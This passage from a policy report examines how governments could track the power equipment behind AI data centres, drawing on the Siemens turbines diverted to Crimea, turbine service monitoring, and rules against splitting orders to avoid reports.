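If the authority had also checked who owned Laidley, it would have found Meta in early 2025. After the refinancing it would have found Blue Owl but not Meta, because Meta's 20 percent stake is below Egan and Heim's 25 percent threshold. Their test of substantial control might also miss Meta, since a tenant does not necessarily control its landlord. An ownership check therefore needs a separate question about who will occupy the site and use the computing.

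### Reporting changes after the order

An updating duty would require the buyer to report when a lease is signed, when it assigns a turbine to a site or moves the equipment, and when a tenant leaves or the site changes hands. The manufacturer cannot carry this duty because it usually has no part in the lease, so the duty would fall mainly on developers, utilities and rental companies. To keep it manageable, the law could cover only tenants with more than a certain share of a site's power.

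The Louisiana case suggests that such a duty would need a firm deadline and a penalty. Miller, who represents opponents of the project, complains that Entergy did not tell the regulator about the new ownership even after Meta had announced it. The motion takes some of its details from a newspaper investigation. The regulator declined to investigate, according to Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe*. Whether Entergy did anything wrong is disputed, but an authority could not depend on newspapers to keep its register accurate.

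The duty would also last a long time. Miller says Meta could leave Hyperion as early as 2033, and Entergy's chief executive told Goldman that another customer could then use the spare capacity. Yearly confirmation of the tenant's name would catch some changes that companies forgot to report.

### Putting the duty on the utility or developer

The authority could instead ask the company that deals with the AI developer. Louisiana already has a version of this. Under the settlement that the Louisiana Public Service Commission (2025) approved, Entergy must regularly report Meta's electricity use, demand and billing data, as well as progress on the power plants. A utility knows who has signed for a large connection and how much power that customer draws, so utility records might replace some supplier reports.

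A utility knows much less about what its customer is doing. Opponents of the Louisiana project said that when they asked for studies to support the amount of power requested, Entergy produced none and several times referred questioners to Meta. Entergy also argued that the regulator had no power to force Meta or Laidley to take part in the case. The judge declined to bring them in, reasoning that the regulator could decide Entergy's application without them. An authority that wanted answers from the end user would need a law that applied directly to that user.

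A utility also cannot report turbines that a site runs for itself, as at Colossus 2, so the duty there would have to fall on the developer or operator. The AI Now Institute's *Require Comprehensive Reporting* proposes a similar duty for all US data centre projects. Before a site opened, and every year afterwards, the project would have to name its developer, any shell companies, its financers, and its "operators and/or end users". That wording might let a project name the operator and omit the AI company, so a law meant to identify who uses the compute should require both. The institute also wants the initial list to be public, which would defeat the purpose of many non-disclosure agreements. Developers would resist a confidential register less.

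This approach spares manufacturers most of the investigation and puts the cost on companies that already have the information, although a utility would probably pass its share on to other electricity customers. But supplier reports would still be needed, because a developer building a hidden cluster could fail to register, and the authority would have no other record to reveal the omission. It would be better for the manufacturer to report the equipment, the buyer and the delivery address, and for the buyer to report the end user and any later changes. A shared order number would connect the two reports and stop the authority from counting a turbine and its generator as separate power supplies. An order with no matching report from the buyer would then be worth following up, whoever's name was on the contract.

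## The Siemens turbines that reached Crimea

An end-use statement can fail even when the seller knows its customer and has the delivery site in writing. In 2017, four gas turbines from a joint venture of the German company Siemens were found in Crimea, which Russia annexed from Ukraine in 2014, although the sales contract forbade their use there. Fox Business' *EU Sanctions Russians Connected to Transfer of Gas Turbines to Crimea* called the transfer one of the biggest known breaches of the European Union's sanctions on Russia.

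### A ban that depended on the place of use

The EU first banned the supply of key energy equipment to Crimea in July 2014, in the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 825/2014* (2014). The ban covered direct and indirect sales to anyone in Crimea, or to anyone elsewhere who would use the goods there. Under a wider regulation that December (European Union, 2014), the place of use was determined by objective evidence, such as the shipment's destination. Companies could still sell power equipment to the rest of Russia, according to Fox Business' *Germany's Siemens says Russia sent turbines to Crimea*, and in that respect the ban worked like a catch-all control.

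Russia had a strong reason to get round the ban. Crimea took about 90 percent of its peak-hour electricity from Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia to Buy Gas Turbines for Crimea From Siemens Subsidiary* (2015). Russian factories could not make gas turbines large enough for the planned power stations. Using many small Russian machines would have made the project about 40 percent more expensive, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Siemens chose to ignore the obvious*, a detailed chronology by a Ukrainian outlet that is very critical of Siemens.

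### The sale

In August 2014 Technopromexport, a subsidiary of the Russian state corporation Rostec, said it wanted to build the Crimean power stations. The EU put Rostec's chief executive under sanctions the next month because of those plans.

On 10 March 2015 Technopromexport signed a contract to buy turbines from Siemens Gas Turbine Technologies, a St Petersburg joint venture in which Siemens held 65 percent. The contract reportedly covered seven turbines, of which the joint venture delivered four for about €112 million. The stated destination was a new power station at Taman, on the Russian side of the strait between Russia and Crimea. The contract prohibited use in Crimea, and Technopromexport guaranteed that it would not install the turbines in any plant connected to the Crimean grid.

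On 30 June 2015 the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti, citing unnamed sources, reported that the turbines were meant for Crimea. The Moscow Times's summary that day said the equipment would go to Taman first, to evade the sanctions, and then to Crimea. Siemens replied that it would abide by the sanctions and could not discuss individual contracts. Two days later it said it had "no reason to believe" the story. Euromaidan Press' *Siemens case* (2017) reports that Ukraine's foreign minister said Kyiv had also warned the German government, EU institutions and Siemens in 2015.

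That October, Technopromexport sold the four turbines to a sister company, also called Technopromexport and registered at the same address. Siemens later told a Moscow court that this second contract left out the restrictions in the first.

German prosecutors say the turbines travelled by ship from Hamburg to St Petersburg between November 2015 and January 2016, according to Mind.ua's *Germany files charges over export of Siemens turbines to Crimea*. The first shipment therefore left at least four months after the Vedomosti article. Siemens says it delivered the turbines to its customer in the summer of 2016, and the newspaper Kommersant reported a shipment to the Taman region that October. The dates probably refer to different legs of the journey.

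A second public warning came in August 2016. Zverev and Stolyarov (2016), in *Crimea power project finalizes plan to use turbines from Siemens*, cited three people familiar with the Crimean plants, who said the buildings could house only Siemens turbines. Siemens categorically denied that it intended to send any there, and said Technopromexport had confirmed several times that it would respect the destination clause. By then the tender to build the Taman plant had closed without any bids.

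Siemens later told Bushuev (2017), in *Siemens sees itself as a victim in the Crimean affair*, that it saw the first reliable signs of a breach in September 2016 and stopped all deliveries when it realised that the Taman project was on hold. It withheld some auxiliary parts. Technopromexport accused Siemens of breaking the contract and asked the St Petersburg police to investigate.

### Discovery and response

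Photographs that seemed to show the turbines in the port of Sevastopol appeared online on 29 June 2017. A few days later, three people with knowledge of the delivery confirmed it to Reuters (*Siemens turbines delivered to Crimea despite sanctions*). Two of them said the turbines had come from Taman, about 16 kilometres from Crimea. Siemens at first denied the report, then acknowledged on 10 July that at least two turbines were in Crimea, and on 21 July confirmed that all four were there.

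In its statement that day, Siemens said that someone had modified the turbines locally and moved them illegally, in breach of the contract. It renewed an offer to buy them back and cancel the sale, but Technopromexport said that Siemens had turned down a chance to take them back in 2016. Siemens also halted deliveries of power equipment to state-controlled Russian customers and announced that it would sell its 45.7 percent stake in Interavtomatika, a Russian engineering company that the builders had reportedly hired to help install the turbines.

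The EU responded on 4 August by imposing travel bans and asset freezes. *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/1417* (2017) added three people and three companies to the sanctions list: a deputy energy minister, a department head at the energy ministry, the Technopromexport director who had negotiated the purchase, both Technopromexport companies and Interavtomatika. Siemens was not on the list. The regulation described the transfer of the turbines as a breach of the terms of their original sale to Russia.

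### The court cases

Siemens and its joint venture asked the Moscow Arbitration Court to annul the March 2015 contract and have the turbines returned. The court refused on 14 December 2017. According to Euromaidan Press' *Siemens fails to convince Russian court that it was duped*, the court found that Siemens had not proved that the buyer deliberately misled it when the parties signed. The court also rejected Technopromexport's counterclaim to strike out the clauses banning use in Crimea, so the ban remained in the contract, but the turbines stayed where they were. Two of the four were reportedly already running, according to Meduza's *A Moscow court says Russia doesn't have to give back the four*, and a second lawsuit by the joint venture was still pending.

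The German criminal case has moved slowly. Prosecutors in Hamburg confirmed in November 2018 that they were investigating three Siemens employees based in Russia, according to *Germany* (2018), a note by the law firm Duane Morris. In March 2024 they charged five people. The prosecutors allege that the five knew the turbines would go to Crimea and stood to gain, through their variable pay, from both the sale and a prospective maintenance contract. All five deny guilt, and Siemens maintains that its customer deceived it.

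On 14 March 2025 the Hamburg regional court sent two former Siemens executives to trial. The Edge Malaysia's *Two ex-Siemens execs to be tried in Germany over Russia sanctions violations* (2025) reports that the court dropped the case against the other three for insufficient grounds, and that the prosecutors appealed. Siemens said that the proceedings were not directed against the company, according to Brussels Signal's *German court puts ex-Siemens executives on trial for alleged Russian sanctions-busting*. No trial date, verdict or ruling on the appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so it is still unclear what the two defendants knew.

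Whatever the outcome, the alleged motive points to a weakness in KYC duties. The sales staff who know a customer best may also earn more if the sale goes through. A law could require someone whose pay does not depend on the order to approve the end-use check.

### Would a report to the government have helped?

The warnings were early, public and largely correct. Vedomosti named the buyer, the decoy site and the real destination before any turbine left Hamburg. But its sources were anonymous, and Siemens had a signed contract that contradicted them. Other signs were misleading. In September 2016 Technopromexport tried to auction the Siemens turbines, which it had already sold to its sister company, and in early 2017 Rostec's chief executive said that Rostec might get turbines for Crimea from Iran.

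A supplier report might have given the German government little new information. According to Euromaidan Press, a Siemens employee told the newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung that the company had asked the government about a sale for Taman before signing the contract. The government reportedly had no objection as long as the turbines did not go to Crimea. If that account is right, the authorities had the essential contents of a supplier report but lacked a procedure for verifying them. The European Commission said that enforcing the sanctions was up to the member states.

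A reporting law could fill this gap by specifying what happens when credible information contradicts an end-use statement. For example, it could let the authority hold a shipment for 30 days while asking the buyer for a land title, a construction permit and a grid agreement. This power would also have to cover foreign subsidiaries, because the seller in this case was a Russian company.

### Checking the stated site

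The strongest evidence available at the time was that the turbines did not match the plant they were supposedly for. At these power stations, each gas turbine would be paired with a steam turbine that runs on its waste heat, and each pair produces about 235 MW. The table compares the four pairs with the plans that Euromaidan Press collected.

| Plan or purchase | Capacity |
|---|---|
| Four Siemens turbines with their steam turbines | 940 MW |
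| Two Crimean power stations, as presented in February 2015 | 940 MW |
| Taman power station, as described in December 2014 | 660 MW |
| Taman power station, as revised in January 2016 | 450 MW |

When Technopromexport signed the contract, the order was about 40 percent too large for Taman but exactly the right size for Crimea, where the company was also the builder. In September 2015, before the first shipment left Hamburg, Russia's official power-system plan through 2021 included the two Crimean stations but no station at Taman.

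The evidence does not prove Euromaidan Press's conclusion that Siemens must have known the turbines would go to Crimea. The energy minister had publicly announced a Taman plant three months before the contract, so the site was not a pure invention. The head of Siemens in Russia also told Vedomosti that customers commonly order the main equipment before a tender for the plant. American utilities and data centre developers do much the same. Anyone writing a chronology afterwards also knows which facts turned out to matter.

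Even so, an official could have made this comparison from public documents in an afternoon, and it would have justified a few questions. The reasons for asking them grew stronger as the Taman plan shrank and its tender failed, which is a reason to repeat the check at shipment instead of relying on the one at signing. An authority could check AI sites in the same way, by comparing an order for a "factory" with the factory's building permit and grid connection application.

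### What the written promise achieved

Technopromexport repeatedly promised to keep the turbines out of Crimea, and a Siemens official said that the last written confirmation came immediately before shipment. Reuters' *Crimean scandal prompts Siemens to retreat from Russian energy* (2017) cites a German magazine's report that President Vladimir Putin gave the German economy minister a similar assurance in September 2016. Putin's spokesman declined to comment.

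These promises did not keep the turbines at Taman. The contract gave Siemens a reason to withhold parts and refuse service, and the EU a documented breach to cite. People who worked on the project said that fear of sanctions among the companies involved also delayed delivery to Crimea by more than a year. But the turbines could be started without the manufacturer's help, though with difficulty, so these measures could at most delay their use.

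Siemens decided to dispatch power equipment to Russia only after confirming that the customer could install it at the agreed site, and to have its own staff control the delivery and set the machine on its foundation. Four days after losing its case in Moscow, it agreed to build a 495 MW plant in Tatarstan on similar terms. Supervised installation is a much better safeguard than a customer's signed promise, because a turbine bolted to a foundation and connected to pipes and cables is expensive to move. It would do little to prevent the diversion of trailer-mounted turbines like those at Colossus 2, which have no permanent foundation. It also confirms where a machine is, but not who uses its power.

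### Size and inspection

The turbines' size made them easy to recognise in Sevastopol, but it did not stop the buyer from shipping them there. In April 2016 the head of Siemens in Russia had reassured Vedomosti that the turbines were 15 metres long and 5 metres across, so anyone could see from space where they were. The buyer moved them by ship twice, counting the journey to Taman.

Siemens staff reportedly visited the storage site after the October 2016 shipment and could see that the turbines were in the Taman region. Coynash (2017), in *The True Cost of Siemens Collaboration in Violating Crimea Sanctions*, objects that if staff did check, they missed the obvious question of why the turbines were there when nobody was building a power station. The turbines also left about eight months later, so the visit no longer showed where they were. An inspector would therefore need to keep returning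 until the equipment was installed, and to look at the construction work as well as the machine.

### How the story came out

Reporters, insiders and procurement documents exposed the transfer. The three sources for the August 2016 story were a person on the project, an employee of a company working alongside Technopromexport, and a person from a firm that had bid for the construction work. This fits Baker and colleagues' argument that every extra company in a secret project adds people who might talk.

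The documents also pointed to Crimea. In Russia's public tender register, 666 of the 730 purchases planned by the second Technopromexport company related to Crimea. In March 2016 the company published specifications for a plant called "Taman1" that carried the same contract number as the Sevastopol power station. In early June 2017 it invited bids to certify four TPE-180 gas turbine modules, although it had no factory that could make turbines. Kommersant's sources said these were the Siemens machines. The photographs from Sevastopol came about four weeks later.

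A private AI company would leave fewer documents of this kind because it does not have to publish its purchases. It would still need contractors and, in many countries, permits, but an investigator would have to know which company or site to look at.

### From a state buyer to a commercial AI site

One case cannot show how often end-use promises are kept, because nobody knows how many other buyers kept theirs, gave up because of the paperwork, or diverted equipment unnoticed. The transfer to Crimea was also unusually easy to recognise as a breach. The EU had banned the use of such turbines there, so a photograph from Sevastopol was nearly enough to prove it. A photograph of the same turbine beside a data centre would not by itself show anything unlawful. The authority would still have to establish whether the operator had declared the site and what the computers were doing.

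Reporters also knew where to look, because Crimea was short of electricity, builders were openly working on two power stations, and only one manufacturer's turbines fitted them. A company building a hidden AI site, by contrast, could choose among several suppliers and locations.

A commercial buyer would be weaker in other ways than Technopromexport, which belonged to the state that wanted the power stations and could call on the police and defend itself in its home courts. A private developer in the seller's own country could lose its bank loans, its warranty and its next delivery, and a judge could order it to return the equipment. The Siemens case is therefore a better guide to how a government might break an international agreement on AI than to how a company might evade a domestic reporting law.

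## What suppliers see after delivery

Gas turbines need expensive parts and specialist repairs throughout their working lives, so owners often sign long-term service agreements. Under these contracts, the manufacturer maintains the turbine and often monitors it remotely. The manufacturer therefore knows much more about the turbine than it did when it took the order. A government could use that knowledge to check a register of orders, which goes out of date as owners sell or move their equipment.

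### How a long-term service agreement works

In December 2025 GE Vernova signed a contract to maintain two gas turbines at a heat and power plant near Riga. Latvenergo's *Maintenance and Services Agreement for TPP-2 Gas Turbines* (2025) lasts ten years and is worth up to about €50.6 million, depending on how many hours the turbines run. GE Vernova inspects the turbines, supplies and repairs parts, and provides engineers. The owner does the daily upkeep, such as changing filters.

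Inspections fall due after a set number of running hours, starts or calendar months, and the contract weights the hours and starts for the conditions in which the turbine ran. An older agreement, General Electric International's *Long Term Parts & Long Term Service Contract* (1999), covered six turbines for the US power company Tenaska. It required inspections of the hottest parts after about 800 and 1,600 weighted starts, and of the whole turbine after about 2,400. GE also had to monitor the turbines in real time and send a technical adviser to the site at least once a month. The agreement could last up to 30 years.

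Hours and starts together roughly show what a turbine is used for. A turbine that covers evening peaks in demand might run 1,500 hours a year with 300 starts, and would reach 800 starts in less than three years. One that supplies a site around the clock might run 8,000 hours a year with five starts. It would take 160 years to reach 800 starts, so its inspections would depend on its hours.

Manufacturers often sell service together with the turbine. GRDA's *Mitsubishi Power Selected to Supply Second Advanced Class Gas Turbine* describes an American utility's purchase that included long-term maintenance, parts and remote monitoring. Siemens Energy's *Middle East* describes a closer arrangement, a ten-year programme for three turbines at a gas liquefaction plant with an engineer stationed on site throughout. GE Vernova (2026) told investors that its backlog of power services had reached $70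 billion, up $9 billion in a year, partly because customers were signing new long-term agreements.

### What the manufacturer can see

In 2018, GE's monitoring centre in Atlanta displayed live operating conditions from 5,000 turbines, generators and other machines (Kellner, *Mission Critical*, 2018). The figure is old and covers several kinds of machine, so it does not show what share of the roughly 7,000 gas turbines in GE Vernova's *Our 2025 Annual Report* the company monitors today. Mitsubishi Power's *TOMONI HUB* lists four monitoring centres, two in Japan and one each in Florida and the Philippines. Siemens Energy's standard service terms provide for its staff to diagnose faults and monitor equipment from its support centres.

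Most of the signals concern the machine's condition. GE Vernova's *Data-driven decisions* mentions vibration, thrust, expansion, bearing temperatures and combustion, which engineers can also adjust remotely. An authority would care more about whether the turbine is running, for how long and at what output. A manufacturer needs this information anyway, because inspections and payments depend on running hours, and GE has guaranteed output and fuel efficiency in its service agreements. The manufacturer can also add up the figures for a whole fleet. In May 2026, GE Vernova (2026) announced that its 128 HA turbines, in 21 countries, had together run for more than 4 million hours.

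Output data would also show how much of a site's equipment is spare. A site with no grid connection might order four 50 MW turbines. Their combined capacity is 200 MW, enough to run and cool about 123,000 H100s, based on Scher and Thiergart's figures and the earlier assumption that cooling takes a fifth of the power. If the data show three turbines running steadily at 40 MW each and the fourth idle, the site is using 120 MW, enough for about 74,000.

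### What the data leave out

None of this identifies the compute end user. If a turbine feeds the grid, its output follows the needs of the whole system, so a supplier could learn little about Meta's consumption from data on Entergy's new units in Louisiana. At a site that generates all its own power, output follows the site's demand but does not show how tenants divide the electricity. The manufacturers of the turbines at Colossus 2, for example, could not tell xAI's workloads from Anthropic's.

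Large training runs can cause sharp swings in power demand when thousands of chips start and stop together. These swings might distinguish an AI cluster from a smelter or a chemical plant, but batteries can smooth them out before they reach the turbine.

Suppliers also can't always tell from the data where a machine is. The data identify the machine, and the contract specifies where it should be. If the owner moved a turbine and reconnected it, the readings might look much the same unless the monitoring system recorded its position. A site visit provides better evidence of a machine's location.

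### Transformers, switchgear and chillers

Makers of other equipment have far fewer reasons to return to a site. Siemens advertises high-voltage circuit breakers that need inspection only every 12 years and maintenance every 25, so an operator could train several generations of AI models between visits.

Transformers have few moving parts and can run for years with little attention from their makers. Many owners fit sensors that analyse the gases dissolved in a transformer's oil, which can reveal a developing fault. GE Vernova reports that more than 50,000 of these monitors are deployed worldwide, but the company may not receive the readings, since owners can use the sensors themselves. Chillers need regular servicing, but a local refrigeration contractor can often do it without involving the manufacturer.

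A rule based on service would therefore work mainly for large gas turbines.

### Using service visits to support a rule

The simplest measure would be for technicians to record a turbine's serial number and location at each visit, and for the manufacturer to tell the authority if these did not match the register. This would cost little because the technician is already there, and the register would rarely be more than a month out of date under terms like Tenaska's. But the measure would not cover equipment in storage. GE's duties to Tenaska began only once each turbine had passed its performance tests, so a similar agreement would not have sent anyone to see the Siemens turbines waiting at Taman.

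Manufacturers already ask service customers for some of the promises that a rule would need. In the Latvian contract, the owner states that it alone owns the turbines, the plant and the site, and promises not to use the parts or services in any nuclear installation. Neither side may sell a controlling interest in itself without the other's consent. If Meta's former subsidiary Laidley had held a service contract on these terms, the turbine maker would have learned about Blue Owl's purchase of an 80 percent stake.

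The owner also may not send American parts or technology supplied under the contract to another country, unless US law allows it. Violating this clause is a material breach, which gives GE Vernova grounds to terminate the contract. But the clause does not stop the owner from moving a turbine within Latvia. A reporting law could fill that gap by requiring notice before any move. A ban would go too far, because relocating turbines is an ordinary business. TTS Energy Services, for example, offers in *Surplus Equipment & Unit Relocations* to move everything from small industrial turbines to the largest types.

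The harshest measure would be to ban manufacturers from supplying parts or service for a turbine taken to an undeclared location. Its effect would depend on how long the owner could manage without the manufacturer's help, and independent service companies already compete for this work.

### Who controls the operating data

The general terms of the Latvian contract cover the use of operating data but not its ownership. GE Vernova may gather and use data on the parts, the turbines and the plant as it sees fit. In return, it may not tell anyone outside its corporate group which owner any piece of data relates to. It could publish fleet averages under this clause, but it would breach the clause if it named the plant in a report to an authority.

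A separate clause on confidential information allows disclosures that the law requires, provided the disclosing company first notifies the other side and helps it try to keep the information confidential. These conditions are reasonable in a commercial dispute, but in a search for a hidden site the notice would warn the operator. The data clause has no exception for legally required disclosures, and it applies "notwithstanding anything to the contrary" elsewhere in the contract.

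A reporting law should therefore state that it overrides both clauses, and let the authority forbid advance notice when it is investigating a site. Such a law would be easier to apply to turbines in the country that passed it. A Swiss company in the GE Vernova group signed the Latvian contract, under Latvian law, for a plant in Latvia, so an American authority that wanted the data might have to ask the Latvian government for help.

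### How Russian plants managed without service

Russia is the best test of what happens when manufacturers withdraw. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, GE suspended most of its Russian operations but kept supporting existing power equipment (Flin, 2023). That support ended in June 2023, when new US sanctions barred American companies from providing engineering services in Russia and restricted original spare parts and access to technical drawings and databases. GE's turbines in the country had a capacity of 5 GW, and the company had closed access to its monitoring system from Russia, according to a report republished in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Russia* (2023). Siemens also refused to maintain its turbines, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia faces possible power shortage due to the impact of sanctions*.

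The power company Unipro lost GE's service at two plants. Interfax's *Unipro sees General Electric refuse to service CCGT power units in 2023* reports that Unipro set up its own repair centre, looked for other contractors to refurbish the parts in its warehouse, and had Russian factories copy parts it used to import. At the end of 2023, its engineers assessed the turbines at one plant without GE for the first time and extended the turbines' operation until the next full inspection. Unipro planned one full inspection for 2024 and two more for 2025.

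Unipro could build on service operations that Western companies had spent years developing in Russia. Some of these companies had learned to repair each other's machines. GE had serviced a Siemens-designed turbine from a centre in Kaluga, which kept its own spare parts and once got a unit running again within 24 hours. Refusing service is less effective where such skills and parts already exist, or where a competitor will take over the contract.

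The withdrawal did cause problems for Russian companies. Mind.ua's *Russian gas exports at risk due to lack of spare parts* reports that they looked for alternatives in China and Iran without success, and that some turned to used parts and turbines. But the damage came slowly compared with a large AI training run, which a developer can finish in months. Forecast International's *Russian Turbine Manufacturers Prioritizing Service Over Production* (2023) found that Russian manufacturers were prioritizing repairs of old machines over building new ones, and judged that the country could get by with less efficient turbines for the time being. bne IntelliNews reports that the grid operator forecast a possible shortfall of 1.6 GW by 2030.

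Stopping deliveries had a much quicker effect, since improvised parts can help only with turbines an owner already has. Forecast International notes that Russia had ordered 20 turbines of a new type from the American company Baker Hughes and had received only four when sanctions stopped deliveries.

A private AI company would probably be more vulnerable than Unipro to losing the manufacturer's service, because it has no national industry to copy parts for it and its lenders might insist on that service. Even so, an authority should be slow to order a manufacturer to refuse service. Once technicians stop visiting and the monitoring link closes, the manufacturer can no longer observe the turbine, at the time when the authority most wants information about it.

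### The conflict with grid security

A link that lets a manufacturer monitor and adjust a turbine could also let an attacker interfere with the turbine. *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026), an August 2026 US executive order restricting foreign-produced grid equipment, warns that such equipment might contain "digital backdoors" that give another country remote access. The order's restrictions can cover maintenance services and remote access as well as hardware, and the Energy Secretary may set conditions on how owners service foreign equipment they already have.

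The bulk-power system executive order mainly targets China. According to Morgan Lewis' *Bulk-Power System Executive Order Adds a New Grid Supply Chain Compliance Layer* (2026), the order by default covers countries under US arms embargoes, of which only China is generally thought to be a major supplier. The monitoring centres of Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Power are therefore not an obvious target, although the Energy Secretary can add other countries or companies. The detailed rules are due around 24 December 2026. According to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026), the Energy Department has asked for comments on subjects including maintenance and remote access.

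The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Prohibited Access to Critical Infrastructure* (2021) bars businesses from knowingly giving direct or remote access to critical infrastructure to companies owned or based in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. It still allows access for "product warranty and support purposes", the kind a turbine maker uses. The Texas Legislature's *An Act relating to critical infrastructure and utilities* kept this exception in the grid's reporting rules in 2025 and added penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

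The exception may be narrowed. In July 2026, Seely (2026), in *Lone Star Infrastructure Protection Act (LSIPA)*, told state legislators on behalf of ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, that 261 companies in its market had reported buying grid equipment from suppliers covered by the law. Nearly all of that equipment was linked to China. Seely suggested that legislators consider requiring security measures for warranty and support access, and applying the law to large computing sites, the sites an AI authority would most want to monitor.

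Within one country the conflict is manageable, because the authority can rely on manufacturers from that country and friendly ones. It is much harder to manage under an agreement between the United States and China. American officials are trying to keep Chinese companies out of the control systems of US power plants, and Chinese officials have the same reason to exclude American companies from theirs. GE's withdrawal from Russia also gives any government that depends on foreign service a reason to train its own technicians. If governments began to use service refusal to enforce AI rules, they would strengthen that reason, and later threats to refuse service would be less effective.

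A one-way link would remove part of the danger. Remote tuning requires sending commands into the plant, but verification needs only outgoing readings, and special hardware can block all incoming traffic. A foreign company would still learn when the plant was running and how much capacity it had in reserve, which would help an attacker choose when to strike. The host government could limit this by collecting the data itself and passing on only monthly running hours, but then the other side would have to trust the host's figures. Escorted visits to read the hour counter and check the serial number would avoid both problems, if the host government let the visitors in.

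## Split orders, used equipment and resale

If a law covered only large new orders, some buyers would switch to purchases it didn't cover. A buyer could split an order into smaller ones, choose used or converted equipment, or take over a machine after its first sale. The table gives rough judgements of how large a site each route could supply.

| Route | 10 MW | 100 MW | 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders of new equipment | Yes, often with a single order | Yes | Yes, after a long wait |
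| Used or converted turbines | Yes | Yes | Possible, but supply is thin |
| Used transformers | Yes | Probably | Doubtful |
| Rented turbines | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Dividing an order

Some developers already buy many small turbines instead of a few large ones. *AI太缺电，意外带火了一门旧生意* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, mentions a project with more than 100 small gas turbines of mixed models and brands at one site. *AI Data Centers Are Buying Used Gas Turbines and Jet-Derived Units* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the same report, describes an order by Crusoe for 13 turbines totalling 650 MW. Buyers can also split transformer orders among sizes, makers or affiliated companies, but they would still have to wait. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) gives an average wait of 128 weeks for large transformers and 144 weeks for those that connect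 power plants to the grid.

Banks have long had this problem with cash. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people who want to avoid a report make several smaller deposits, a practice known as structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* makes this a crime when done "for the purpose of evading" the reports, even if each deposit is otherwise lawful and the money was honestly earned. The offence also covers attempts and anyone who helps. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person is also breaking another federal law or the structuring is part of a larger pattern of illegal activity. A parallel provision covers cash payments to ordinary businesses.

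An equipment law could likewise make it an offence to split an order to avoid a report, and could cover a contractor who helped. But prosecutors would struggle to prove the purpose, because a developer has a good business reason to use three transformer makers, while few people have one for depositing $9,000 on three successive days. According to The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, analysts think some buyers book capacity with several suppliers at once. The offence would mostly deter contractors and lawyers from helping. To find split orders, the authority would need a rule that adds them up whatever the motive.

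### Adding up the pieces

eCFR's *Aggregation* requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must count transactions at all its domestic branches together. Other businesses add up payments over a longer period. In an example from the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports relating to currency in excess of $10,000* (2013), a lawyer who receives $8,000 in cash from a client one month and $4,000 the next for the same case must report the $12,000.

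In another example, a gambler bets $3,000 in cash at each of five windows at a racetrack. If the cashiers have no reason to know who is betting at the other windows, each bet counts separately, and the track does not have to report the $15,000. Competing transformer makers are in much the same position, because none of them sees the others' sales. The authority would have to add up each buyer's purchases itself, which it can do only if sellers also notify it of sales below the main threshold.

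Suppose the law requires a full report for any order of 50 MVA or more, and also when a site's orders exceed 100 MVA within any 12 months. A developer orders four 40 MVA transformers, each from a different maker, in September, November, February and April. No order reaches 50 MVA, so the per-order threshold produces no report. A 100 MVA limit per calendar year would also miss these orders, because each year's total is only 80 MVA. The rolling 12-month total reaches 120 MVA in February and triggers a report.

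A 12-month window is too short for power equipment, however. A campus that ordered a 40 MVA transformer every seven months would order 240 MVA in three years without exceeding 80 MVA in any 12 months. A running total that falls only when equipment leaves the site would be better.

The cheapest arrangement would be to require a short notice for every transformer above a low floor, such as 10 MVA, and full KYC checks only once the site's total passed the threshold. The authority could then collect far more notices than it uses. Orrick (2026), a US law firm, summarises a letter in which two members of Congress say that about 21.5 million reports of cash transactions over $10,000 were filed in 2025. The letter cites a 2024 GAO finding that law enforcement had accessed only 5.4 percent of such reports. The *STREAMLINE Act*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would raise the cash threshold to $30,000.

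The Treasury has also lowered the reporting threshold in places where it wanted more detail. PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch* describes an order that made money-transfer and similar businesses in certain border areas report cash transactions of $1,000 or more between March and September 2026. An equipment regulator could likewise lower its reporting threshold for a limited time in a region where other evidence pointed to an undeclared site.

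### Owner numbers and site numbers

Notices from different sellers can be added up only if they share an identifier. A company name is not a reliable identifier, because developers routinely set up a separate company for each project. FinCEN's *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses with Common Ownership* (2012), guidance from the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, presumes that separately incorporated businesses are independent even if they have the same owner. A bank combines their transactions only if it finds that they are not run separately, for example because they share staff, an address and money.

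An equipment law should not presume that every project company is a new customer. Buyers should have to give an identification number for their ultimate parent as well as their own, so that the authority can add up purchases across the group. False ownership information would still make the total wrong.

A site number is harder to avoid, because the equipment has to be installed somewhere. The authority could issue one when a developer first applies for a building permit or a grid connection, and forbid sellers from shipping equipment above the threshold without it. The number would have to cover more than one address. Colossus 2, in the Memphis area, gets power from turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, so a total for the data centre's address alone would omit those turbines.

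A site total would miss a cluster that a developer had spread over 20 places, as in Scher and Thiergart's example, but an owner total might reveal it. The site total is more useful for a campus whose turbines, substation and buildings belong to unrelated companies, because an owner total would miss it.

### Used and converted turbines

The market for used turbines is busy because new ones are scarce. Orders worldwide stood at 110 GW at the end of 2025, against manufacturing capacity of 60 to 70 GW a year, according to EconoTimes' *Data Center Developers Seek Used Turbines as Orders Outstrip Capacity* (2026). A new order in the United States now takes about six years on average. New turbines cost $2 million to $2.5 million per megawatt, used ones in good condition cost $1.5 million to $1.7 million, and refurbished ones cost about $1.3 million, according to Bot Mutiny.

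Two used 14.5 MW turbines recently sold for $12.5 million, when new ones would have cost about $35 million and taken five years to arrive. The pair could run a 10 MW site with one turbine in reserve. They sold for about $0.4 million per megawatt, while used machines usually cost $1.5 million to $1.7 million per megawatt, so prices clearly vary widely with model and condition. At the usual rate, 100 MW would cost $150 million to $170 million, which an AI developer could afford. It is more doubtful that a developer could buy a gigawatt of used turbines. No public count of those for sale seems to exist, and 凤凰网 describes the stock as too limited to fill the gap in supply.

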